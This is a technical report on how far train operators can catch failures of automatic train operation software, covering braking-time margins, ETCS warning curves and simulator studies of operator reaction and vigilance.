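| 0.99 | 1 per 100 million hours | 200 years | 100 times |

An operator who catches half the failures improves safety only by a factor of two, whereas engineers look for a factor of a thousand or more when they add a second computer. Large gains require a *p* very close to 1, where a small error in the estimate matters a great deal. A safety case that assumes *p* is 0.9 when it is actually 0.5 understates the rate of uncaught failures by a factor of five.

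The formula also leaves out the hazards that operators add. If their mistakes, such as cutting out protection on the wrong train, create a hazard once per 2 million hours, the total in this example with *p* = 0.9 rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 per million hours, which reduces the gain from tenfold to less than twofold.

How much of this credit a railroad may claim depends on the kind of system. For a vital system, Appendix C in effect sets *p* at zero for the hazards the system covers, because the design must be safe even if the operator does nothing. With a non-vital overlay, the crew provides the main protection and the equipment catches their errors. An overlay that catches nine errors in ten gives a tenfold improvement, but if operators come to rely on it and make twice as many errors, the improvement falls to fivefold. This is the over-reliance the agency had in mind when it answered GE.

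### Why the fraction caught is not a constant

A single measurement of *p*, perhaps from a simulator, should not be used throughout the safety case, because *p* depends on the failure and the conditions. An operator may well notice that the train is not slowing for a familiar station in daylight, but has almost no chance of noticing in time if the equipment misses a stopped train just beyond a curve in a tunnel. If the brakes have failed, noticing may not help at all.

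Suppose that 80 per cent of unsafe failures are conspicuous and the operator catches 95 per cent of those, while the other 20 per cent are hidden and the operator catches only 10 per cent of those. The operator then catches 78 per cent of all unsafe failures, but hidden failures make up more than four-fifths of the failures the operator misses.

If engineers now eliminate nine-tenths of the conspicuous failures, unsafe failures fall by 72 per cent. Uncaught failures fall by only about 16 per cent, because the operator was already catching nearly all of the failures that the engineers removed. The overall *p* drops from 0.78 to about 0.34, though the operator is as good as before. Using the old figure in a safety case would give a third of the true rate of uncaught failures.

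The rarity of unsafe failures probably lowers *p* as well. At one unsafe failure per million hours, an operator who drives 1,000 hours a year for 30 years has about a 3 per cent chance of ever encountering one. Each uneventful shift gives the operator more reason to trust the equipment.

The regulator's remedy for doubtful assumptions is to compare them with experience in service, but unsafe failures are too rare for that to work here. The example fleet would take about 20 years to produce ten. If operators caught nine of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *p* would still run from about 0.55 to above 0.99, so operators might be roughly halving the risk or nearly eliminating it. Simulator experiments can supply more failures, but the participants may be expecting them.

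The Federal Railroad Administration warned in 2005 that some methods of estimating human reliability, such as the Human Cognitive Reliability model, assume that people never make slips (unintended actions, such as reaching for the wrong control despite knowing what to do) or lapses (forgetting a step). A safety case that uses such a model must add another method to cover these errors.

### What European rules expect at GoA2

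European railways use the international scale of automation grades, under which the operator at GoA2 is responsible for the doors and for keeping a lookout, but not for checking whether the protection system is right. If automatic operation fails and the operator does nothing, the train still stops, much as Appendix C requires.

European Union law also sets targets for equipment on main-line railways. Under the Union's common safety method for risk assessment, a technical function whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident needs no further risk reduction once its failure rate is at or below one per billion operating hours. For the fleet in the example, that is one failure every 2,000 years on average. An operator who caught half of these failures would lengthen the average interval to 4,000 years, which would hardly justify employing one. The case for the operator at GoA2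 therefore rests mostly on the lookout's job and on getting the train moving again after a breakdown.

The scale assigns these tasks without specifying how to keep the person doing them attentive. On a metro, frequent stops help. On an intercity line with an hour between stations, an operator at GoA2 could spend that hour watching the track without driving. A US designer working under Appendix E would at least have to consider whether that was acceptable.

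## How many seconds does an operator have to override the software?

An operator can catch a software failure only if enough track is left to stop the train. The seconds available depend on the train's speed, its brakes and how far ahead the operator can recognise the danger. For some ordinary combinations of these, even an alert operator has no time to override the software.

### Deriving the time margin

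Suppose an operator could first recognise a danger, such as a stopped train, from a distance *D*. The time margin, *t*, is the longest the operator can take to notice the danger, decide and act, and still stop short of it.

During that time the train keeps running at its current speed, *v*, and covers a distance *vt*. The operator then presses the emergency brake, but the braking force takes a moment to build up. Engineers simplify this by pretending that the train runs unbraked for a short period, *b*, the equivalent brake build-up time, and then brakes at full strength. It covers another *vb* in that period. Finally it slows at a steady rate, *a*, over a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Together the three distances must not exceed *D*, so:

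*t* = (*D* − *v*²/2*a* − *vb*) / *v*

Dividing by the speed gives *t* = *D*/*v* − *v*/2*a* − *b*. A faster train leaves the operator less time because it reaches the danger sooner and takes longer to brake.

The formula assumes level track, a stationary obstacle and a train that holds its speed until the brakes apply. A 1 per cent downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.1 m/s². An oncoming train leaves the operator much less time, because both trains are closing the distance.

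### A metro train at 80 km/h

If a metro train is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) and its operator can see a stopped train 300 metres ahead, the operator has about 4 seconds to apply the emergency brake in time. This assumes that the brake takes one second to build up and then slows the train at 1.3 m/s². The train travels 22 metres during the build-up and 190 metres while braking, which leaves 88 metres for the operator to react.

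If slippery rails cut the deceleration to 0.7 m/s², the train needs 375 metres to stop, which leaves no margin. Even if the operator pressed the button the instant the other train came into view, the trains would collide at about 37 km/h. A deceleration of 0.7 m/s² is a reasonable planning figure. The European Union's rail agency publishes a braking calculator with three default caps on the deceleration that ETCS may assume on slippery rails, two of 0.7 m/s² and one of 1.0 m/s² (ERA, 2024).

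| Speed | Time margin on dry rails (1.3 m/s²) | Time margin on slippery rails (0.7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 22 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 10.6 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 4.0 seconds | None |
| 90 km/h | 1.4 seconds | None |

All the figures in the table assume 300 metres of visibility. The train would have to slow to about 62 km/h for its operator to have 4 seconds to override the software on slippery rails. The San Francisco system's 25 per cent speed cut in such conditions would slow it to 60 km/h.

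The operator's margin depends on visibility as much as grip. At 80 km/h on dry rails, an operator who can see less than 212 metres ahead has no margin, which can easily happen on a curve in a tunnel.

A late override still makes the collision less severe. In the dry case, the train hits the other train at about 27 km/h if the operator is one second too late, and at about 39 km/h if the operator is two seconds too late. At 39 km/h it has roughly a quarter of the energy it had at 80 km/h. A safety case that counts only prevented collisions therefore somewhat undervalues the operator.

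### What has to happen in those four seconds

The operator has to notice that something is there, work out what it is, decide to override the software, and move a hand to the brake button. The four seconds start when the danger comes within range, whether or not the operator is looking, so spending one of them reading the cab display leaves three for these steps.

An operator takes longer to work out what is happening when software is driving. An operator driving by hand who sees tail lights has to judge whether they are on the same track. An operator supervising the software must also judge whether it is about to brake, and the natural way to find out is to wait a moment.

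Suppose the software normally slows the train at a rate *s*, the emergency brake slows it at *a*, and both take equally long to build up. If the software fails to start braking when it should, the operator of a train moving at speed *v* can wait *v*/2 × (1/*s* − 1/*a*) seconds before using the emergency brake and still stop at the intended point. If *s* is 0.8 m/s² and *a* is 1.3 m/s², that is 5.3 seconds at 80 km/h and 2.7 seconds at 40 km/h. On slippery rails, grip limits both brakes, so the emergency brake may be no stronger than the ordinary one, in which case the operator has no time to wait.

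In the 80 km/h example, ordinary braking would need 331 metres, so the software should have started braking 1.4 seconds before the operator could see the other train. If the train is still at full speed when the tail lights appear, there is already a fault. At that speed, though, few people could reliably distinguish braking that starts 331 metres out from braking that starts at 300.

The four-second figure also means that the service brake is not enough, and the operator has to use the emergency brake. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) notes that frequent emergency braking can damage both the train and the track, and a sudden stop can throw standing passengers to the floor. An operator who has watched the software brake correctly thousands of times has good reasons to hesitate, but four seconds leaves little time to do so, whatever reaction times simulator experiments may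 measure.

### At 300 km/h

A train slowing at 1 m/s² from 300 km/h takes 83 seconds and about 3.5 kilometres to stop. The 2.5-second brake build-up time in ERA's high-speed example adds 208 metres. An operator who recognised an obstacle one kilometre away and braked instantly would still hit it at about 264 km/h.

At this speed, an operator who relies on eyesight is hardly a backstop against obstacles on the track. But *D* can exceed the sight distance if the operator learns of a problem by other means. If a signaller radios a warning of a landslide ten kilometres ahead, or the cab display shows a speed limit for which the software is not slowing, the operator may have a minute or more. On a fast line, nearly all such early information has to come from equipment or other people.

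### When the software accelerates instead of braking

A wrong throttle command uses up the margin faster, because the train gains speed while the operator is deciding. Suppose a train is approaching a station at 40 km/h and the software accelerates it at 0.8 m/s² instead of braking. The emergency brake can slow it at 1.3 m/s². The table ignores brake build-up time, which would add 11 to 14 metres to the stopping distance for each second of build-up.

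| Operator's delay | Speed when braking starts | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 km/h | 0 m | 47 m | 47 m |
| 2 seconds | 46 km/h | 24 m | 62 m | 86 m |
| 4 seconds | 52 km/h | 51 m | 79 m | 130 m |

The four-second delay adds 82 metres to the stopping distance, compared with 44 if the train had held its speed. With an unwanted acceleration *g* and a delay *τ*, the total stopping distance is *v*²/2*a* + (1 + *g*/*a*)(*vτ* + *gτ*²/2). With these numbers, every metre the train travels under the wrong command adds 1.6 metres to the total, which is the metre itself plus 0.6 metres of braking to remove the extra speed.

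To stop from 40 km/h at an ordinary 0.8 m/s², the software should begin braking 77 metres before the stopping point. If it accelerates there instead, the operator has about a second and a half to press the emergency brake and still stop in the right place. The error is easy to notice because the motors get louder, the operator feels a push from the seat instead of a pull forward, and after two seconds the train is about 11 km/h faster than it should be. An overrun is usually harmless at an ordinary platform, but not at the end of the track.

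The operator may not be able to override the software with the throttle. Under ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, a chapter of its handbook for ETCS operators, the driving software ignores the operator's traction commands while it is engaged, so an operator who wants less power has to brake or disengage the software.

### How signals give the operator time

US railroads must space their signals so that an operator who brakes normally from a yellow signal can stop at the red one beyond it. The rule (eCFR § 236.24) measures the distance from the yellow signal and includes no separate allowance for reaction time, so the operator has to see the signal and react before reaching it. At 60 mph, a signal visible from 400 metres gives the operator 15 seconds to do so.

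Because the rule excludes emergency braking, it also leaves a safety margin. A passenger train that slows at 0.5 m/s² needs about 720 metres to stop from 60 mph. If its emergency brake slows it at 1.0 m/s², it needs only 360. An operator who misses the yellow signal therefore has about 13 seconds after passing it to apply the emergency brake and still stop at the red one.

Automatic equipment may also take up to 8 seconds to start applying the brakes after it receives a more restrictive indication, and a train at 60 mph travels 215 metres in that time. Railroads must allow for this delay when they space the signals. Where signals appear in the cab, a change to a more restrictive one must set off a sound that continues until the operator acknowledges it.

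A system in continuous contact with the track must brake if the operator fails to acknowledge or obey the signal. A system that reads signals only at fixed points has to brake only if the operator fails to acknowledge the signal, and it may allow up to 30 seconds for this. A train at 60 mph covers about 800 metres in that time. The rule does not require this second type of system to stop a train whose operator presses the button out of habit and carries on.

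When signals cannot show whether the track is clear, the remaining option is to go slowly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Speed, restricted* defines the US term, restricted speed, as a speed that allows stopping within half the range of vision, and never more than 20 mph. With 100 metres of visibility, a train at 20 mph must be able to stop within 50 metres. If the obstacle is stationary, the other 50 metres give the operator 5.6 seconds to react before braking. The low speed makes this one of the few arrangements in which human eyesight is an adequate safeguard.

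### How ETCS gives the operator time

A fixed signal is in the same place for every train, so a train with poor brakes has to approach it more slowly. Under ETCS, each train's onboard computer instead calculates where that train must begin to brake, and updates the result several times a second based on the train's speed, its brakes and the slope of the line.

The calculation works backwards from the danger point. The computer first finds the distance the train needs under emergency braking, using a deceleration the brakes can reliably deliver. It then adds the distance the train will cover while the brakes build up, allowing for any acceleration. The result is the emergency brake intervention limit, the last point at which the equipment can apply the emergency brake and be relied on to stop the train in time. Before that limit, the computer leaves room for an optional service brake intervention,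 a warning, and time for the operator to respond.

The distances in the table come from a sample calculation for a train approaching a stop at 160 km/h, given in the handbook for ERA's braking calculator. The cues come from ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, another chapter of the operators' handbook, and describe someone driving by hand.

| Limit | Distance from the target | What the operator sees and hears if the train has not slowed |
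|---|---|---|
| Indication | 1,740 m | Speed display turns yellow, with a single sound |
| Permitted speed | 1,360 m | Display turns orange, with another single sound |
| Warning | 1,280 m | A sound that continues while the train is too fast |
| Service brake intervention | 1,190 m | Display turns red and the service brake applies |
| Emergency brake intervention | 1,100 m | The emergency brake applies |

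The design explicitly includes time for the operator to respond. In ERA's passenger examples, the operator has 9 seconds from the indication until the permitted speed begins to fall. If the operator doesn't respond by then, the equipment intervenes 4 seconds later. Both times are fixed values in the ETCS specification, so they don't change if the operator is tired. In two freight examples, the operator has 15.3 and 19.7 seconds instead of 9, because freight brakes build up slowly.

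At 300 km/h, the indication comes 7,513 metres before the danger point. The operator's two allowances take up 750 and 333 metres of that, about a seventh in total. The rest is far more than the 3.5 kilometres in the simple calculation because ERA makes cautious assumptions. Its example train runs downhill on wet rails. The computer uses a braking rate that the train would reach or exceed on dry rails in all but one in a billion emergency stops, then reduces that rate for wet rails.

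Thirteen seconds is generous compared with four, but the operator has this time only to avoid an automatic stop. An operator who does nothing is still safe, because the equipment brakes the train. ERA compares this automatic braking to a parachute, and says that in older systems, which react only when a train passes a red signal, the parachute opens too close to the ground.

### Why the warnings fail when the limit is wrong

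Every limit in the sequence comes from the same calculation. If the computer has no record of a stopped train ahead, it has no target to brake for. The display stays grey, no sound plays, and the operator must rely on eyesight alone, as in the Fort Totten collision. A train at 160 km/h that slows at 1 m/s² after a build-up time of 3.5 seconds needs 1,140 metres to stop. An operator who first sees the stopped train from 800 metres away cannot stop short of it, although a correct ETCS limit would have prompted braking in time.

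A limit can also be in the wrong place. On trains whose make-up varies, staff enter the braking power as a single percentage, and the computer converts it into a deceleration. Suppose a wrong entry makes the computer assume 1.0 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 0.7. At 160 km/h, this moves every limit 423 metres, or 9.5 seconds, closer to the danger point. The yellow display, the sounds and the automatic braking still come in the right order, so the operator has no reason to suspect an error. The operator now has only 3.5 seconds, instead of the usual 13, in which the emergency brake could stop the train in time. If the operator leaves the stop to the equipment, the train passes the danger point at about 88 km/h.

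Railways can guard against some of this by making pessimistic assumptions about braking. ERA calculates the indication point for the same three-coach train twice, once with detailed brake data and once with only the brake percentage. The indication comes at 2,107 metres with the detailed data and 2,464 metres with the percentage, so in this case using less detailed data gives the operator an earlier warning. But allowing for uncertain brakes doesn't help when the system has failed to detect a train.

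The high reliability figures for ETCS do not cover these cases either. The onboard equipment must not fail to command the brakes more than once in a billion hours, but ERA explains that this target applies to the equipment's response to the information it receives. The target does not cover incorrect information or brake failures.

The operator may also be looking in the wrong place to notice a problem. ERA states that under full ETCS supervision the operator must watch the cab display and need not look out for lineside signals. This is sensible as long as the display is right, but any time spent watching a wrong display is subtracted from the sight-based margin.

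Automatic driving also removes some cues. ETCS still provides full protection against overspeed and overrun in this mode, according to ERA's *Automatic driving mode*. But ERA's handbook shows that, in at least one cab configuration, ETCS suppresses the information, overspeed and warning sounds and withholds its own service brake intervention while the software is braking towards a target. Presumably the software runs so close to the permitted speed that the sounds would be a constant nuisance. An operator who is supervising, and may be bored, therefore gets fewer audible prompts than one who is driving and already paying attention.

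The driving software cannot command the emergency brake, and ERA classes its functions as unrelated to safety. The operator gets the most help when the ETCS limit is correct, although the equipment can then handle the software's failures alone. If the limit is wrong, the operator's warnings come late or not at all.

### Which failures leave time for an override

Software can also brake when it should not. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, found that ETCS could intervene even if a train was braking gently and would still stop, for example, 30 metres before its target. The company's automatic driving engineers had asked whether this could happen.

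One reason is that the calculation assumes the train will hold its current speed until the emergency brake takes full effect, even when it is already slowing. Suppose a train is slowing at a steady 0.6 m/s² and will stop 30 metres short of the target. When it has slowed to 80 km/h, the target is about 442 metres away. With a build-up time of 4 seconds and a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the computer allows 89 metres for build-up and 353 for braking, which also comes to 442. It therefore applies the emergency brake, although the train would have stopped short of the target without it.

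Such a stop leaves the operator plenty of time. It is harder to judge whether the braking was unnecessary, because the equipment may have detected something the operator cannot see.

The table sets out the four kinds of failure. The times assume dry rails and the metro figures used above.

| Failure | Cue for the operator | Can an override work? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed braking | The train holds its speed past the usual braking point | Often. The operator has about 2.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 5.3 at 80. If the protection limit is correct, the equipment also brakes the train. |
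| False acceleration | Louder motors, a push from the seat, rising speed | Only if the operator acts almost at once. On a station approach at 40 km/h, the margin is about 1.5 seconds. Correct protection limits again provide a second chance. |
| False clear track | Nothing in the cab; only the sight of the obstacle, or a radio call | Sometimes. At 80 km/h with 300 metres of visibility, the margin is 4 seconds. On slippery rails or at 300 km/h, sight alone usually leaves none. |
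| Unnecessary braking | The train slows for no visible reason, perhaps with a red display | There is no rush. The operator can take over from faulty driving software, but should not bypass protection without evidence that the line is clear. |

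## How quickly and reliably do operators notice that something is wrong?

An operator who has four seconds to stop a train needs part of that time to notice that something is wrong. Researchers have measured how long this takes by staging obstacles and equipment faults in train simulators. The best recent measurements come from professional operators who were driving by hand and knew that objects would appear, so the results show what operators can do when they are alert and looking. In older experiments, students supervised automation, which is closer to the operator's job as a backstop, but none of the staged faults was a wrong command from the software.

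### Spotting an object on the track

In a German research project, 43 qualified operators drove simulated trains and sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) presents 711 of the reactions as an open dataset. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analyses 690 reactions from the same experiments. The project aimed to set a benchmark for driverless trains. European law lets a developer justify a new system by comparing it with an existing, acceptably safe one, which can be a human operator.

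Eighteen of the operators used a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin, and 25 used one at the German Aerospace Center. Each cube appeared when the train was about 800 metres away, on straight and nearly level track. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres across, and either the bright orange of a safety jacket or a brown with about half the contrast against the background. Some runs used ETCS, and others used PZB, a German protection system that checks trains only at fixed points. In a third set of runs, the operators drove on sight at 40 km/h or less, ready to stop for anything on the line.

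The table gives typical reaction times, with the approximate distance left to the cube in brackets. The times are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very slow reactions than ordinary averages are. The large cubes are the 180-centimetre ones at the Aerospace Center, and the small cubes are the 90-centimetre ones in Berlin.

| Cube | 40 km/h, on sight | 40 km/h, PZB | 100 km/h, PZB | 160 km/h, ETCS |
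|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, bright | 1.4 s (780 m) | 2.9 s (770 m) | 1.2 s (770 m) | 1.1 s (750 m) |
| Large, dull | 1.5 s (780 m) | 6.4 s (730 m) | 1.6 s (760 m) | 1.5 s (730 m) |
| Small, bright | 9.9 s (690 m) | 10.8 s (680 m) | 5.6 s (640 m) | 4.6 s (600 m) |
| Small, dull | 13.4 s (650 m) | 11.1 s (680 m) | 7.8 s (580 m) | 4.8 s (590 m) |

The size of the cube on the screen had the greatest effect on reaction time. In Cogan and colleagues' statistical model, operators took more than four times as long to react to the smallest cubes as to the largest. Low contrast increased reaction time by 25 per cent.

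Operators reacted sooner on faster trains, but this did not leave them more room. They took about 2.4 times as long at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, and the faster train covers 2.5 times as much ground each second, so both trains had travelled about equally far when the horn sounded. One would expect this if operators reacted once a cube appeared to reach a certain size. At 160 km/h the train went about 14 per cent further than at 100 km/h before the operator reacted, and it would also have needed far more distance to stop.

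The quickest times were partly due to the screen, which made the cube look larger than it would on a real line. A real 180-centimetre cube 800 metres away would take up about 7.7 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) in the operator's view. It took up 7.6 on the Berlin screen but 13.4 at the Aerospace Center, as much as a real cube would from 460 metres. At 100 km/h under PZB, operators typically needed six to seven seconds to notice this cube in Berlin and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds at the Aerospace Center. The simulators also differed in other ways; for example, the Berlin cubes stood up to three metres to the side of the track's centre. Still, the Berlin times are probably the better guide to how quickly operators would notice an object of that size on a real line.

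Operators driving on sight reacted in 47 per cent less time than those driving under PZB, perhaps because they were watching the track more closely. However, everyone drove on sight last, so the extra practice at spotting cubes may also have made them faster. Cogan and colleagues had expected ETCS to slow reactions, because it gives operators more to look at in the cab, but found no significant difference from PZB. The routes differed and most operators had little experience with ETCS, so the result does not settle whether a cab display makes operators worse at keeping a lookout.

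### From reaction times to the fraction caught

The spread of reaction times matters more to a safety case than the typical time. In Cogan and colleagues' model, the typical reaction to the largest bright cube at 100 km/h under PZB takes 1.4 seconds. The spread in the model implies that about 90 per cent of reactions would come within four seconds and one in twenty would take more than five. For the smallest bright cube, the typical time is six seconds, and only about 30 per cent of reactions would come within four.

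These fractions are rough because they assume that the logarithms of the reaction times follow a bell curve, and Tagiew and Balaji could not rule out that they don't. The error would probably be greatest among the slowest reactions, which are the most likely to end in a collision. The back of a stopped train 300 metres away would look about two and a half times as wide as the largest cube, so an operator looking ahead might well notice the train sooner than the cube.

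Differences between operators accounted for only about 22 per cent of the unexplained variation. Most of it was within individuals, so the same person could be quick with one cube and slow with the next. A railway could not get a reliable backstop simply by hiring people with fast reactions.

The most useful figure for a safety case would be the chance that an operator has not reacted after a given number of seconds. Cogan and Milius, in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, estimated this for 18 operators, apparently the Berlin group, using a method medical researchers use to study survival times.

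Tagiew and Balaji note that neither the project's report nor the cleaned data includes the number of cubes the operators missed. If every operator met every planned cube, there should have been 756 reactions, but the dataset has only 711. The other 45, about 6 per cent, may include failed recordings as well as real misses, so operators probably missed fewer than 45 cubes.

Nearly everything in these experiments favoured the operators. They knew that cubes would appear, they had a clear view, and on average they rated themselves as alert or fairly alert. They were told to sound the horn for every cube and not to worry about braking, so they did not have to judge whether an object was dangerous. None of them was supervising automation. Cogan and colleagues expect reactions on a real railway to be slower.

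### What operators see on real track

Tagiew and Balaji also collected earlier measurements of how far away people can detect things on a railway. In German field experiments, the median distance was 240 metres for a person, 300 for a car and 400 for a person in a safety jacket. At night it fell below 60 metres for all three. Russian trials in good light found an average of 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 for a child-sized one. In the simulators, operators typically reacted when the object was at least 580 metres away, probably because they expected a wide, brightly coloured object to appear suddenly.

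The metro train in the earlier example needs 212 metres to stop from 80 km/h on dry rails. An operator who detects a person at 240 metres has just over a second to decide and brake. An operator who detects a child at 186 metres cannot stop the train in time, although braking would still reduce the impact speed.

Japanese accident records give much shorter distances, with a median of 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because accident records leave out cases where the operator saw the obstacle early enough to stop.

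Tagiew and Balaji cite another estimate, which comes closer to measuring the fraction of problems that operators catch. The estimate comes from an analysis of accident data from an unnamed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. It found that operators can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and about 12 per cent across all conditions. These operators were looking for hazards the software could not sense, so the figures apply to their work as lookouts and are weak evidence of how often operators would catch a wrong command.

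### Faults that show only on the instruments

Two US simulator studies from the 1990s tested people supervising automation. In the earlier one, reported in *Human Factors Phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005), 12 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each trained for six hours, then ran a simulated high-speed train for nine hours. The train shuttled between two stations 50 kilometres apart at up to 300 km/h.

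Each student spent one three-hour session in each of three modes. In manual mode, the student did all the driving. Under partial automation, cruise control held a speed the student chose, and a separate system made the station stops. Under full automation, an autopilot did all the routine driving, and the student only watched for trouble.

The researchers staged three kinds of emergency. In a brake failure, the pressure on a gauge slowly fell until the student switched to another compressor. In a motor failure, one of four current meters dropped to zero, and the student had to cut the power and reset a circuit breaker. In the third kind, a car was stuck on a level crossing, and the student had to brake. The table gives the response times in seconds, from 24 emergencies of each kind in each mode.

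| Emergency | Measure | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Mean | 22.8 | 32.7 | 22.0 |
| | Standard deviation | 16.3 | 30.4 | 16.4 |
| | Range | 5.5–61.9 | 5.6–119.2 | 4.4–78.1 |
| Motor failure | Mean | 11.4 | 20.1 | 12.7 |
| | Standard deviation | 15.1 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| | Range | 2.7–78.7 | 2.6–122.6 | 2.9–38.6 |
| Car on crossing | Mean | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
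| | Standard deviation | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| | Range | 0.9–14.8 | 1.0–14.8 | 1.3–17.4 |

Response times to brake and motor failures varied much more under partial automation than in the other two modes. For the stuck car, Lanzilotta and Sheridan found no significant difference between the modes in the average or spread of response times. They concluded that cruise control had drawn the students' attention away from the instruments and out of the window.

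The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A single response of 122.6 seconds accounts for about half of the variance in response times to motor failures under partial automation, and one of 78.7 seconds accounts for most of it in manual mode. The researchers compared the variances with Bartlett's test, which assumes that the data follow a bell curve and can give a false positive because of a few extreme values. They also did not directly measure where the students were looking.

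The result for the stuck car is only partly reassuring, because cars could get stuck only at a few known crossings, and Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggest that the students may have paid more attention as they approached them. Automation may do little harm to alertness where trouble is likely, but operators have no such hint of where an unsafe failure will occur.

Brake and motor failures lasted until the student dealt with them, so the experiment could not measure how often people miss such failures. It does show that people can be slow to notice a gauge. The fastest response to any of the 72 brake failures took 4.4 seconds, so none would have met a four-second deadline. The pressure fell gradually, though, and a failing brake compressor does not require an instant response.

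Nine of the 12 students felt least aware of what was happening under full automation, although half of the group liked that mode best. The students found the task fairly boring even in manual mode. Lanzilotta and Sheridan believed that 15 hours per person was far too short for real complacency to develop.

### How many faults do people miss?

*Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) used a later version of the same simulator. Participants had 12 seconds to reset a motor failure and 20 to reset an overheating wheel bearing. After that, the fault cleared itself and counted as missed. Twelve people, most of them MIT students, made a 45-minute trip in each mode. In this version, cruise control left all the braking to the participant.

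The table shows how many faults they detected in each third of the trip. There were nine faults in each third for every mode.

| Mode | First 15 minutes | Second 15 minutes | Third 15 minutes | Total detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 2 |
| Partial automation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 of 27 (67%) | 3 |
| Full automation | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 6 |

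Across all three modes, participants caught 61 of 81 faults, or 75 per cent. The differences between modes were not statistically significant, and with so few faults the true rates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 62 to 94 per cent for full automation and 46 to 83 per cent for partial automation.

Detection fell slightly over the trip, from 22 faults in the first 15 minutes to 19 in the last, a decline that was only just statistically significant. False alarms also fell, from six in the second 15 minutes to none in the third. Marinakos and colleagues found little change in participants' ability to tell a fault from normal running. But participants became clearly less willing to report one, and by the end of the trip they wanted stronger evidence before they acted.

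That kind of caution could be dangerous in a real cab, because an operator who has come to expect that nothing is wrong may take longer to press the emergency brake, even when the evidence is the same. The participants also had a financial reason to hesitate, since they lost bonus points for resetting a fault that did not exist.

Marinakos and colleagues wanted faults to be rarer than in the earlier study, which they say had six on each 45-minute trip. But Lanzilotta and Sheridan's published design for that study has four to eight emergencies in a three-hour session, or one every half hour on average. By that account, faults were more frequent in the later study, at about one every 20 minutes. In both studies, faults were more than a million times as frequent as in the safety-case example, where an unsafe failure occurs once in a million hours.

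When a car blocked a crossing, participants stopped furthest from it in manual mode. One stopped 95 metres short in manual mode but only about 4 metres short in each automated mode. The average differences were statistically significant only if one assumes from the start that automation could not have helped. Marinakos and colleagues think participants saw the car just as early in the automated modes but then lost time finding out how fast the train was going. One participant described having "to jump from passively driving to actively driving".

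The researchers paused the simulation at intervals, blanked the screens and asked participants about the state of the train. Under full automation, participants were least accurate about speed but most accurate about bearing temperature, the train's position and the state of the motors. Under partial automation, they were most accurate about speed. Many had found it hard to set the cruise control with the keyboard, so they kept watching the speedometer to see whether the setting had worked.

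In both studies, people handled equipment faults worst under partial automation, but the researchers explain this in opposite ways. Lanzilotta and Sheridan thought cruise control drew attention to the world outside, while Marinakos and colleagues thought it held attention on one dial in the cab. Each explanation may be right for the version of the controls used in that study. If so, a railway cannot use the level of automation alone to predict how well its operators will notice faults.

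### The untested fault: a wrong command

Neither study tested a wrong command from the automation. The brakes, motors and bearings failed and cars got stuck, but the autopilot drove as designed. Marinakos and colleagues state at the end that their staged faults had nothing to do with the control system itself, although they sometimes call them train control failures. They expected people to find a control system failure even harder to detect if it came without a warning, because people depend more on a system that has always worked.

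The staged faults give different evidence from a wrong command. A current meter that reads zero clearly indicates trouble to anyone who looks at it. When a train is still running at full speed towards a station, the software may be faulty or may be about to apply the brakes. False acceleration is easier to feel than to see, but both studies used a desk or mock cab with screens, so participants could not have felt it.

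The closest evidence in either report concerns car drivers. Marinakos and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Stanton and Young of three studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. When the system failed, drivers collided with other vehicles more often than when they were driving manually. They may have expected the system to respond. Train operators have more training than most motorists, but they also supervise automation for much longer and see it fail less often.

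### Why attention fades

People's performance declines during long spells of monitoring, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999), in *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation*, reviewed the research on this effect for the Federal Railroad Administration. The research began in the Second World War with people who watched radar and sonar screens for infrequent signals. Later studies showed that monitoring gets significantly worse after about 30 minutes.

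This finding may be the source of the unexplained 30-minute figure in Appendix E to Part 236. The agency requested the paper from its human factors team for positive train control shortly before it proposed the rule. If the figure did come from this finding, the rule applies it oddly, because the research is a reason to limit how long an operator only monitors, and the rule sets no such limit.

Sheridan and colleagues also say that people generally perform best under moderate demands. People become bored and drowsy when they have too little to do, and they cannot take everything in when they have too much. Sheridan and colleagues repeat, without vouching for it, a story about inspectors at a cola bottling plant. More bottles came out clean when somebody added cockroaches to a few of them at the start of the line, presumably because the inspectors then had something to find.

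Even an alert operator can over-rely on automation, which Sheridan and colleagues define as relying on a system more than its designers or managers intend. They stress that some reliance is sensible, because nobody has enough attention to check everything that usually works. According to one line of research they cite, an operator can't fairly be called complacent until someone has worked out how often the operator should check, and even an operator who checks at the ideal rate will sometimes miss a failure.

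If an operator looks at the speedometer every 10 seconds and a fault leaves only 4 seconds to act, the operator has a 4 in 10 chance of looking in time. If the operator checks every 20 seconds, the chance falls to 2 in 10. Checking more often would help, but each look inside the cab takes time away from watching the track, and an obstacle on the track is much more likely than a software fault.

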